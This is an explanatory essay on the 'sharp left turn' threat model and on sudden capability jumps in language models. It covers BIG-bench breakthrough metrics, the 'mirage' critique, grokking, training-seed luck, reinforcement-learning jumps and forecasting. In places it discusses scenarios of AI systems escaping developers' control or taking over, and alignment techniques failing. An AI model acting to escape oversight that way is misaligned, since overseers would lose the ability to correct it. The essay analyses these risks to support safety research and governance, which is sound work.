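Judging by these papers, the systems generate ideas well once they have a question, rely heavily on people or outside checks to select among those ideas, and accumulate knowledge only in a limited way. They do not yet meet all three conditions across many fields. However, papers take months to appear, so these may understate what the newest models can do. A transition that takes years could also begin before any system fully meets the conditions.

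If developers solve continual learning, some alignment techniques may no longer apply. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference talk, points out that many methods of testing and aligning models assume one model that stays the same. A company might approve a model in March, but by June the model could have learned from millions of conversations and no longer be the system that was tested. Even a slow version of Byrnes's transition would then bring about something close to the DeepMind group's Claim 2.

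### How the phrase is used now

The main text of *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction to the risk of extinction from AI, makes its case without the phrase "sharp left turn". It argues that many alignment problems do not appear while systems are too weak to be dangerous, so developers will have to solve them on the "first critical try". It compares the situation to deciding whether to trust someone with great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. The argument resembles Claims 2 and 3 but doesn't depend on a sudden jump, since even slow progress would eventually produce the first system able to take over. The phrase doesn't seem to have become prominent again in MIRI's 2026 writing, though it may well appear somewhere.

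Other people use the term more loosely. A reader told Byrnes that "sharp left turn" made him picture something getting out of control overnight, and argued that steady, expensive progress made this less likely. Byrnes answered that his own version doesn't have to happen overnight. The reader's argument against a sudden loss of control was reasonable, but it didn't apply to the transition Byrnes had described.

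The table shows what each version requires, which can be less than its author expects to happen.

| Version | Abruptness | Many domains at once | Failure of old alignment techniques | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | Yes, capabilities leap forward, though he gives no timescale | Yes, in fields as different as physics and psychology | He predicts it by default, but mostly uses "turn" for the leap itself | Not a stated condition, though he imagines a system that could threaten the world almost singlehandedly |
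| Vika and colleagues, first post | Optional | Many domains, but not necessarily at the same time | Yes | No, though several of their mechanisms involve a system that teaches itself |
| Byrnes | No, it may take years | The ability to learn must extend to any domain, but expertise can come gradually | No, but he thinks it could well follow | Yes, this is the defining feature |
| Loose use | Yes, often "overnight" | No | People lose control, for whatever reason | Not specified |

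## What counts as a breakthrough capability

The phrase "breakthrough capability" has no agreed definition. Nobody seems to have coined it the way Soares coined "sharp left turn", which later writers revised.

The word "breakthrough" comes mainly from the BIG-bench study, *Beyond the Imitation Game* (2022), for which Srivastava and colleagues assembled more than 200 tests for language models. On some tests, scores stayed low across the smaller models and then jumped at a larger size. The researchers called this breakthrough behaviour. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, published the same year, Wei, Tay and colleagues called nearly the same thing an "emergent ability", and that term caught on more widely. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), Xia, Artetxe and colleagues treat the two terms as nearly interchangeable.

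Policy writers have mostly used other terms. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a 2023 review, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, but "breakthrough capabilities" is not one of them. The nearest is "critical capabilities", abilities that could enable extreme impacts in a particular domain, such as hacking or building weapons. That term refers to what an ability can do in the world, while the BIG-bench term refers to the shape of a performance curve. The phrase's absence from one review suggests that it had no standard definition in policy writing, though some policy writers may have defined it.

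### Two definitions from 2022

Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". CSET points out that this leaves out suddenness and unpredictability, which Wei and colleagues clearly consider important. Suppose five models of increasing size score 2%, 16%, 31%, 45% and 60% on a test. The ability is nearly absent from the smallest model and present in the largest, so it arguably fits the definition, but Wei and colleagues would not call such a steady climb emergent. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe emergent abilities as ones where performance stays close to random guessing up to some threshold of scale, then rises well above it.

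Wei and colleagues' arithmetic example combines three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On 14 BIG-bench tests, a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat random guessing, though larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this. It therefore makes little sense to say that an ability "emerges at 13 billion parameters" without saying in which models.

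Researchers also apply the term to techniques. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, did not help small models with mathematical word problems but helped large ones a great deal. Training models to follow written instructions harmed the performance of those with 8 billion parameters or fewer and only helped at around 100 billion. Other researchers soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design.

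The BIG-bench definition is narrower in that it covers test scores but not techniques. However, it is also broader, because a jump from a mediocre score to an excellent one can count even if the smaller models already did much better than chance. The BIG-bench team also calculated how much of a breakthrough each test showed, whereas Wei and colleagues sort abilities into emergent and not emergent.

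### Measuring a breakthrough

The calculation starts with one score for each model, in order of size. The range, I, is the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest score belongs to a smaller model than the lowest one. The next step is to take the difference between each score and the one after it. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, restate the two measures as follows:

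- **Linearity** = I ÷ the root mean square of the differences
- **Breakthroughness** = I ÷ the root median square of the differences

The root mean square is the square root of the average squared difference. The root median square uses the median instead of the average. One very large difference raises the average a lot but has little effect on the median, so a curve with a single jump gets a low linearity and a high breakthroughness.

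For example, five models might score 2, 3, 4, 5 and 60. The range is 58. The differences are 1, 1, 1 and 55, and their squares are 1, 1, 1 and 3,025. The average of the squares is 757, whose square root is about 27.5, so linearity is 58 ÷ 27.5, or about 2.1. The median of the squares is 1, so breakthroughness is 58 ÷ 1, or 58.

If the scores rise evenly from 2 to 60, every difference is 14.5. The mean and the median are then the same, so both measures equal 58 ÷ 14.5, or 4. This is the highest linearity possible with five models, while breakthroughness has no upper limit.

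The table adds three more invented curves, which bring out some oddities.

| Scores, from smallest model to largest | Breakthroughness | Linearity |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 60 | 58 | 2.1 |
| 2, 16.5, 31, 45.5, 60 | 4 | 4 |
| 2, 5, 1, 4, 60 | 16.7 | 2.1 |
| 40, 41, 42, 43, 98 | 58 | 2.1 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 (no fifth model yet) | 3 | 3 |

In the third row, the low scores vary by a few points, as test scores often do. The jump is about as large as before, but breakthroughness falls by more than two thirds. In the fourth row, the smallest model already scores 40, which on many tests would be far better than guessing. This curve gets the same values as the first one on these measures, but Wei and colleagues would not call the ability emergent if the small models already had it.

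The last row shows what a researcher would have seen before anyone trained the largest model. The four scores lie exactly on a straight line, and extending it predicts a score of 6 for the fifth model, which actually scores 60. Breakthroughness can be used to describe a jump after it has happened, but not to predict one.

The formulas also use the models' sizes only to rank them. If the first four models had between 1 and 4 billion parameters and the fifth had 500 billion, the "jump" from 5 to 60 might be a gradual climb across sizes nobody tested. Xia and colleagues found the two measures weren't enough to pick out the right curves, so they also checked the curves by eye.

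Whether a capability appears suddenly can also depend on luck. Developers usually train one model at each size, but the result depends partly on the random seed, a number that determines the model's starting parameters and the order in which it sees the data. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to count from one number to another, using 250 seeds at each size. They trained the models on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60. The task and training data were identical, but as the models grew, scores jumped with some seeds and rose almost in a straight line with others, so a researcher who used only one seed could have reported either result.

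Zhao and colleagues define a "breakthrough capability" as one where the results of separate training runs cluster into groups, typically successes and failures, instead of spreading around one average. By this definition, an ability could count as a breakthrough at a single model size. This use of the phrase is reasonable, but a reader with only the BIG-bench meaning in mind would misread it.

### Four meanings that people mix

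People use "breakthrough" and "emergent" for at least four things: a jump in scores on one test as models get larger, a jump in performance during one training run, an ability nobody forecast, and an ability that matters for safety. These can occur together, but none implies the others.

Xia and colleagues studied Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, using copies Meta had saved at intervals during training. On six BIG-bench tests, the finished models showed the breakthrough pattern, with scores that stayed low up to a certain model size and then improved suddenly. But within each training run, scores on the same tests climbed gradually, though with a good deal of fluctuation.

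These results are compatible because scores on the six tests rose mainly after a model's error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level. The small models finished training before reaching that level. The large ones passed it and kept improving gradually, which looks like a leap to anyone who compares only the finished models. Most of these leaps are also harmless. Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities includes, for example, unscrambling the letters of a word and converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling.

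A jump during training can also be missed when only finished models are compared. Xia and colleagues cite earlier work that found that models abruptly acquire in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, during training. If models of every size did this in their first week of training, all the finished models would have the ability, and a chart of their scores against size would show no jump. Xia and colleagues found no abrupt changes of this kind in what they examined.

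Whether anyone forecast an ability depends on the forecasters as much as on the model. CSET describes a competition run by Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in which people bet real money on future test scores. In 2021, forecasters badly underestimated how well language models would do on some tests by 2022. The next year's forecasts were much more accurate. A score can rise steadily and still surprise people who expected slower progress, so these underestimates are not evidence of a jump.

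A model can also have an ability that nobody has noticed. *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Wei and Tay, 2022) points out that researchers may not know everything current models can do when given a few examples, because nobody explicitly built those tasks into the training. A better prompt found a year after a model's release may therefore reveal an ability that surprises its developers.

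An ability can be dangerous without being sudden or surprising. Wei and colleagues report that larger models are more likely to memorise parts of their training data, which could include private information. They argue that such risks deserve attention whether or not they fit the definition of "emergent". To take a hypothetical case, a company's models might get slightly better at writing fraudulent emails with every release, as the company predicted, until the emails are good enough to trick people out of their money.

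CSET's example of a model that suddenly becomes able to find and exploit serious software flaws could combine several of these meanings. The ability would be dangerous, it might appear as a jump between one model and the next, and its developers might not have expected it. People who work on policy worry most about this case, so they might understandably use one word for all of it.

### How governance writers used unpredictability

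Prediction matters for policy because if developers could predict what their next model would be able to do, they could prepare for its dangerous abilities before training it. Otherwise, they can find out only by training the model and testing it, and they may have little time to add protections if a dangerous ability appears all at once.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, starts from the claim that scaling up models can produce dangerous capabilities "unintentionally and unpredictably". It recommends the following steps:

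1. Evaluators test advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work too.
4. The developers analyse the capability and put precautions in place.
5. They resume work only when they meet certain safety thresholds.

Versions of the proposal range from a voluntary promise backed by public pressure to a legal duty. The proposal includes the caveat that an agreement among competitors to stop work could break antitrust law, which forbids companies from restricting competition.

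The same reasoning supports testing a model before its release. Suppose a company releases a model in January and discovers in June that the model can break into hospital computers. Anyone with access has had five months to use that ability, and if the company published the model's parameters, it can't take back the copies. If the company had discovered the ability by testing in December, it could have decided not to release the model.

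Testing has serious limits, though. According to CSET, it took almost a year after GPT-4's release to design and carry out a study of whether the model helped people plan biological attacks. The study compared groups with and without access to a language model, and researchers spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring the plans. It found no clear sign that the models of the time helped. CSET also notes that a test can show that a model has an ability but generally can't show that it lacks one, since a better prompt might bring it out. Unexpected abilities are especially hard to test for because someone has to think of the test first.

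This policy argument doesn't depend on the BIG-bench kind of jump, because a dangerous ability that arrived gradually would need testing too. After a 2023 paper argued that many jumps are artefacts of how researchers score the tests, the science committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that "rigorous statistical analysis" had debunked Wei and colleagues' paper. Even if the committee were right about the curves, developers might still be unable to foresee what their models will do. Someone would need to know in advance which smoother measure to track, and CSET doubts that this would be easy for something as complicated as planning a biological attack.

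Lawmakers who want to require testing need a rule for which models it covers. The Institute for Law & AI describes three ways of defining a "frontier" model. One is based on the amount of computation used in training, for instance more than 10²⁶ calculations. Another compares the model's abilities with those of the best existing models. The third, called an "unexpected-capabilities threshold", refers to capabilities that could seriously threaten public safety. The review also mentions a proposal that a good definition should let people tell whether a model is covered before its release, and ideally before anyone builds it.

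Breakthroughness would be a poor choice for such a rule. A developer could calculate it only after training and testing the larger model, and a model that became dangerous gradually would never trigger it. A limit on training computation is much easier to apply in advance, but PaLM succeeded on 14 tests that larger models failed, even though it was trained with less computation. If those tests had measured dangerous skills, a limit set between PaLM and the larger models would have missed PaLM, the only one with those skills. A law could use computation to decide which models to test, as long as nobody assumed that models below the limit were safe.

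### Why a breakthrough is not yet a sharp left turn

A jump on a BIG-bench test is only weak evidence of a sharp left turn, because it usually appears between separate models, each trained from scratch, and involves one task. When a larger GPT-3 model could add, it didn't also become an expert in bioengineering, and its addition score didn't measure its alignment.

A jump during training is somewhat closer to a sharp left turn, because it happens to a single system. But a model that suddenly learns to use examples in its prompt may use them exactly as its developers want. Even an unforeseen and dangerous ability need not involve a failure of alignment. If a model unexpectedly became excellent at finding flaws in software, it would be a serious security risk in the wrong hands. But if it reported the flaws only to its operators and stopped when they told it to, it would still be aligned with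 its developers, as far as anyone could tell from that behaviour.

A sharp left turn could happen without a breakthrough of the BIG-bench kind, since the DeepMind group's version doesn't require an abrupt transition. A researcher who watched only for jumps would miss a gradual transition. Whether the argument is still convincing without a sudden jump in general capability is a separate question.

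To connect a breakthrough with a sharp left turn, researchers would have to measure capability and alignment in the same system before and after the breakthrough. They could test the system in many fields it had no training in, and check whether it still did what its developers intended in situations where it had new options.

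## Why test scores jump

As developers add parameters, data and computing power, a language model's loss usually falls smoothly, but its scores on some tests stay flat and then jump. Researchers have attributed this to how the tests are scored, to luck in individual training runs, and to real thresholds in learning. More than one explanation can apply to the same jump, but they differ in how much warning developers would have.

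### How scoring can create a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many emergent abilities result from the choice of metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a score. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose the right answer has 20 tokens, and the test gives credit only if all 20 are right. If each token has the same chance of being right, independent of the others, the chance of getting credit is the accuracy per token raised to the 20th power.

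| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers that get the mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

A researcher comparing four models of increasing size might see steady progress when counting wrong tokens. If the same researcher counted only perfect answers, there might be almost none from the smallest model and then a steep rise as the models get larger. Longer answers make the rise steeper. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes are not independent, but they find that treating them as independent gives curves much like the published ones.

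Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets 70% of tokens right would produce a perfect answer about once in 1,250 attempts, so it would probably score zero on a test with 100 questions.

Multiple-choice tests also distort progress because they usually give a mark only if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. On a question with two options, a rise in that option's probability from 49% to 51% changes the mark from 0 to 1, while a further rise to 99% has no effect on the mark.

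Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in three ways. In the first, they asked four GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted only fully correct answers, performance on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to correct them, performance improved smoothly. They also added more test questions and found that even the smallest model gave fully correct answers more often than chance.

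They then looked at published results from BIG-bench. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence. Another researcher had compiled a list of emergent abilities by hand, and more than 92% of them appeared under two metrics, one that required an exact match and one that marked multiple-choice answers right or wrong. They replaced the multiple-choice marks for Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer, and the jumps disappeared.

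Finally, the researchers deliberately created jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. Networks that compressed and rebuilt photographs improved steadily with size, but their scores jumped when the researchers counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cut-off. Networks that recognised handwritten characters also seemed to gain the ability suddenly when they had to get several characters right in a row.

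The GPT-3 experiment is the most convincing of these, because the answers stayed the same and only the scoring changed. The image experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that one did so in any particular language test. The paper states that it does not claim language models can't have emergent abilities, so the US congressional committee that declared emergent abilities debunked went further than the research.

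A good objection to the word "mirage" is that people often need the whole answer to be correct. A bank transfer fails if one digit of the account number is wrong, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. For someone who needs 20 correct tokens, an improvement from 0.90 to 0.99 accuracy per token turns a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, point out that the measure people care about may itself be discontinuous. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise accept that the best metric depends on what people want. The jump in usefulness is therefore real, but someone who had tracked accuracy per token could have predicted it.

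### Luck between training runs

A jump can also come from comparing one lucky model with one unlucky one, as in the counting experiment by Zhao and colleagues (ICML 2026). They also tested addition, training 200 copies of the model at each size on sums with up to 35 digits and testing them on 40-digit sums. At many sizes, the copies formed two clusters, one that had learned a method that worked on longer sums and one that mostly failed.

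As the models grew, the share of successful copies increased fairly gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Suppose that successful copies score 95 and failed ones score 5, and that the chance of success at four sizes is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. The average score rises fairly steadily, from 14 to 32, 59 and 86. But for a developer who trains one model at each size, the most likely scores are 5, 5, 95 and 95.

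To test whether the clusters were another product of all-or-nothing scoring, Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token. They used the worst token rather than the average because one fatal mistake would barely change the average. Loss changes continuously, and so does the largest of several losses, so this score has no pass mark that could separate two nearly identical models. The two clusters remained, which means the copies differed in what they had learned.

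Training large language models from scratch hundreds of times was too expensive, so the researchers started with a Qwen model that had half a billion parameters. They replaced the weights in its last layers with random values and trained it further on a mixture of news articles and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most copies scored near zero because they failed to answer in the required format. At 10%, some stayed near zero and others reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. A model three times as large, trained on the same 10% mixture, scored about 25% or better every time.

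The split at 10% also appeared in a continuous measure of loss on the exam questions. But the loss on the general training data formed a single smooth cluster, so a developer who watched only that loss could not have told which copies had learned to take the exam.

In another experiment, networks learned to turn statements into questions. The training examples were consistent with two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main one. The rules give different results for a sentence such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first rule produces nonsense. Most of the networks with six layers learned the correct rule and scored 100% on such sentences, but some learned the other one and scored 0%. The CoinRun agent's training was similarly consistent with both getting the coin and going right. Luck can therefore affect how a system generalises as well as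 how skilled it becomes.

Capacity matters as well as luck. Single-layer networks never learned to count beyond the lengths they had trained on, however wide they were. Zhao and colleagues conclude that each task needs some minimum capacity, which can be well below the size at which most copies succeed. Their evidence comes from small models and partly randomised ones, so it is uncertain how much luck matters in the largest systems.

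### Real thresholds in learning

Sometimes a single network changes abruptly as it trains. The best-known case is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly learns to solve new ones. Alethea Power and colleagues reported it in 2022 in small networks. Many studies of it use modular addition, which works like a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) describes how accuracy on new examples is still no better than chance when accuracy on the training examples is nearly perfect, and then jumps too.

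One proposed cause is the formation of circuits, groups of components in a network that do a job together. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how simple circuits combine into more complex ones called induction heads. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a text and "Harry" appears again later, an induction head helps the model predict "Potter". Research from 2022 linked the sudden appearance of in-context learning to induction heads that formed during a short period of training. A two-part circuit may do little until both parts are in place, so gradual changes in each part could produce a sudden change in performance.

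*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises a more formal account from physics, a model of grokking by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel in which a network has two stable states, one that memorises and one that generalises. With enough training, the generalising state becomes the more stable of the two, and the network switches to it abruptly, much as water turns to ice when cooled far enough, even though each step of gradient descent is small. Wang still considers the leading explanations, including circuit formation, qualitative, so they are of limited use for predicting when a given network will change.

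Grokking doesn't always happen. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a model reached about 98% on the kinds of addition and subtraction it had trained on, but stayed at 0% on the held-out problems despite prolonged training. Grokking may still matter for large models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that longer training could lead to new generalisation even when developers run short of good text. The 2025 review reports that researchers have also found grokking in the training of large language models, with different abilities arriving at different times. If that is typical, it counts against the optional claim in the DeepMind group's threat model that all of a system's capabilities generalise at once.

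Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found thresholds in loss. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on text from the same collection and gave them 12 tests in English and Chinese. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam, and English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems), the models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2.

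This agrees with what Xia and colleagues found in Meta's OPT models, where scores that seemed to leap with model size were rising gradually once the error fell below a certain level. Here too, scores climbed gradually once the loss was below 2.2, so the curve bends rather than jumps.

Du and colleagues also checked whether the threshold came from the metric. On the two exams, the probability that the models gave to the right answer began to improve at the same point as their accuracy. Their Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but until the threshold it was no better than 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options a 25% chance. A model can improve a bad Brier score just by becoming less confident in its wrong answers, so a smooth Brier curve doesn't necessarily show a smoothly growing ability. This weakens the case that Schaeffer and colleagues made with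 LaMDA.

Learning the multiple-choice format may explain part of the jump on MMLU, as Zhao and colleagues suggest. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because scores on a reading test with a similar format rose steadily in Du and colleagues' models, and the word problems were not multiple choice. Du and colleagues suspect that the four tests are harder. They also warn that a loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to their own training text and their way of dividing it into tokens. Another developer therefore couldn't use that threshold to tell from its model's loss what the model can do.

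### Jumps during reinforcement learning

Much of the recent progress in reasoning has come from reinforcement learning in which a program rewards the model only if its final answer is right. Some researchers argued that this only makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve in a few of many attempts. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested that claim in *RL Grokking Recipe* with puzzles based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game about factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the solutions and wrote new puzzles, so the model could not have seen the answers in its training data.

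A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Training it with a pass-or-fail reward didn't help, because no attempt earned the reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that its programs passed. This helped at first, but progress levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions. They then continued training that model with the pass-or-fail reward. It solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 more steps, then suddenly learned to solve nearly all of them.

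The choice of metric doesn't explain this jump. The model went from never solving the puzzles to nearly always solving them, and its partial-credit score had levelled off well before then.

However, the new skills had limited reach. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, and its success rate jumped to about 70% around step 200. It could then solve 60% to 70% of some problems that combined skills it had learned separately, such as when the container moved and gravity also acted on the ball. It scored in single digits on the hardest versions of the training tasks and stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion. The breakthrough spread to similar problems, far short of the mastery of unrelated fields that a sharp left turn would involve.

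Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, offer an explanation for such plateaus. They studied problems that require a number of steps in sequence, with a reward only for the correct final result. In their simplified model, if Δ is roughly the chance of getting one step right and L is the number of steps, the strength of the learning signal is proportional to

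Δ^L × (1 − Δ).

The first part of the formula is the same calculation as for the 20 tokens. At 80% accuracy per step, a model solves a 5-step problem about a third of the time but a 45-step problem only about once in 23,000 attempts, so it almost never gets a reward to learn from. At 95%, it solves the 45-step problem about 10% of the time, which is often enough to learn from its successes. The second part shrinks as the model approaches perfection, because there is less left to learn.

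In reinforcement learning the score is also the reward, so all-or-nothing scoring changes how the model actually progresses, whereas in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments it changed how progress looked.

Practice on easier problems can help a model learn harder ones. If the training set contains problems of many lengths, practice on short ones raises the accuracy per step until slightly longer ones become learnable, and the process repeats. If the next length is several times longer, the model has to become almost perfect on the short problems before it makes any progress on the longer ones. In that case, the theory predicts a long plateau and then a jump.

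Huang and colleagues tested this on multiplication with two Qwen models. When the numbers in the training problems got longer in small steps, the models learned each length soon after the one before and made some progress even on the longest. When the steps were large, accuracy on the next length took much longer to improve, and accuracy on the longest stayed at zero. The experiment therefore supports the prediction of long plateaus better than the prediction that a jump will eventually follow. However, it varied only the length of the problems, while hard problems in real life may require knowledge that easy ones don't.

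### Whether developers can forecast a jump

Forecasting is fairly easy once a model has begun to improve at a task. Snell and colleagues cite work by OpenAI that predicted performance with 1,000 times more computing power. Forecasting is much harder when every existing model is still guessing. Snell and colleagues tried to use only such models to predict when a future one would begin to do better than chance.

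Their method relies on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task. A fine-tuned model starts to succeed at a higher loss than a model that sees only a few examples in its prompt, and more fine-tuning data moves the starting point further. The method has four steps:

1. Take copies of a small model from different stages of its training, all of which are still guessing at the task.
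2. Fine-tune them on different amounts of task data, and find the loss at which success begins for each amount.
3. Fit a curve to those points, in which the starting loss depends on a power of the logarithm of the amount of data.
4. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, which gives the loss at which an ordinary model should begin to succeed.

The researchers fitted the curve using versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They counted a prediction as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the true starting point. A nat is a unit of loss, and a difference of 0.1 nats means that one model gives the correct next token about 10% more probability than the other on average. When the researchers used all the small-model data, their predictions succeeded on all four tests, often with an error much smaller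 than 0.1 nats.

They then removed the most advanced of the small models to see how early they could have made the forecast.

| Test | Subject | How far ahead, in training computation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

Predictions from further back failed, and on GSM8K one prediction failed narrowly between two that succeeded. None of these forecasts would have reached far enough ahead to cover a company's next model if it used ten times as much computation as the last one.

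The researchers also made a forecast they could not check. Meta's Llama 2 models, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of the problems in a difficult programming test. The method predicted that a version trained on the same data would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. At that point, its loss would be only about 0.15 nats lower than the 70-billion-parameter model's. A forecast within 0.1 nats would have counted as a success, but at that scale an error of that size could mean that the model needed was more than twice or less than half the expected size.

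Snell and colleagues do not know why fine-tuning moves the starting point. It might speed up a change that more training would have brought anyway, or it might bring out an ability the model already had. The second possibility resembles a capability overhang, and would mean that the method had partly detected an existing ability rather than forecast a new one. Like ordinary testing, the method works only for abilities that someone has thought of, and it also needs training examples for them. The researchers say it may work less well for AI agents, which have to combine many skills.

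### How much warning a developer would have

Suppose a company's models have always scored zero on a test of breaking into a simulated computer network, and its newest model succeeds 60% of the time. If the break-in takes 20 steps and every one must work, a success rate of 97.5% per step would produce that result. The previous model might have managed 75% per step and succeeded about once in 300 attempts, which a short test could easily record as zero. The jump would be an artefact of all-or-nothing marking, but the danger would still be real. The company could have anticipated that danger by scoring the steps separately.

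If the ability depends on a threshold in loss, scoring the steps might reveal nothing, because the earlier models could all do equally badly on each one. If the new model is only a few times larger, the company might still forecast the jump by fine-tuning the earlier ones. It would then have to train them to break into networks, and it would need to guard the resulting models.

If the result depends heavily on luck, the company could at best estimate the odds. It might train many small models and learn that 30% of runs at a certain size should succeed, but it would not know what its one expensive run had produced until it tested the model. It also could not infer much about the next run from a score of zero, because another model of the same size, trained on the same data with a different seed, might be able to break in.

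Jumps during reinforcement learning look hardest to predict at present. Large gaps in difficulty between training problems are a warning sign, but difficulty alone doesn't reliably predict a jump. Sun and colleagues tried preparing a model for the *Manufactoria* puzzles with each of two other puzzle families of similar difficulty. One led to almost complete success on *Manufactoria* and the other to very little. A company that tested its model only before and after such training could notice the change weeks late, so it would have to keep testing during training.

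## Whether the argument needs a sudden jump in general capability

A sudden jump in general capability is broader than a model suddenly learning to add or to solve one family of puzzles. Soares expects such a jump, while the DeepMind group left abruptness out of its main claims. To work out whether the danger depends on a jump, we first need to define one, because the same progress can look smooth or sudden depending on the chart.

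### Smooth on one chart, sudden on another

A discontinuity is a step much larger than earlier progress would predict. Whether a step counts as one depends on how progress is measured and what it is plotted against. Suppose a system gains one point of ability each time its developer doubles the computing power used for training. The developer doubles it once a year for ten years, then opens an enormous data centre and doubles it ten times in the eleventh year. The system's ability follows a straight line when plotted against the number of doublings, but when plotted against time it jumps in the eleventh year, rising as much as it did in the previous ten.

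The reverse can happen too. If developers keep computing power fixed for three years but improve their algorithms every month, ability rises steadily over time but forms a vertical line when plotted against computing power.

The arrival of DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero looks like a jump when progress is plotted against time. In *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit says he thinks the jump is much less pronounced when progress is plotted against how much learning the programs did.

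Whether growth looks sudden depends as much on the choice of measure as on the choice of axis. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though people can measure it only vaguely. The year it goes from 5 to 15, the result is a paper in a minor journal, but the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. If researchers later find the right measure, they will see the same rate of growth in both years, but that won't have helped anyone who was watching for changes in society.

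### Counting a jump in years of progress

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, measures a jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate would have produced the same improvement. If the best chess program had been gaining 50 rating points a year and a new program beat the record by 300, the jump would be worth six years. An actual advance in computer chess in 2007 was worth a little over five years.

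Jumps of more than about ten years' progress seem to be rare on measures that people care about. AI Impacts had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases, but had not finished its search. The count also depends on judgement about how to extend the earlier trend.

The measure doesn't work for a quantity that has always been zero. The number of scooters of a new brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production, which counts as infinitely many years of progress, so AI Impacts leaves such cases out. This could matter for AGI, because the number of AI systems able to take control of the future also stays at zero until the first one exists. AI Impacts replies that if the first version of a technology were important, some broader measure with a longer history, such as people's ability to turn resources into profit, would also jump, though such broad measures seldom do.

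The number of years of progress in a jump is also a poor guide to its importance. Five years' progress in chess programs changed little outside chess, but one year's progress in general AI could be hard to cope with if it arrived in a day.

AI Impacts also considers reasons why AGI might be an exception to the low base rate:

- **Copying.** Once developers have one AGI, they can run a great many copies. But this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, where it replaces a slightly worse audio player, so the total changes gradually.
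- **One simple idea.** If intelligence depends on a single simple insight, whoever finds it could make huge progress in one step. But people have invented many simple things before, and large jumps are still rare.
- **Uneven skills.** A self-driving car has to be good enough at everything before it can replace a human driver, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety could therefore jump. But something similar should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another, and it doesn't seem to produce many large jumps.

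AI Impacts has seen no argument convincing enough to make it expect a large discontinuity near AGI. It considers the question open and notes that many thinkers disagree.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano

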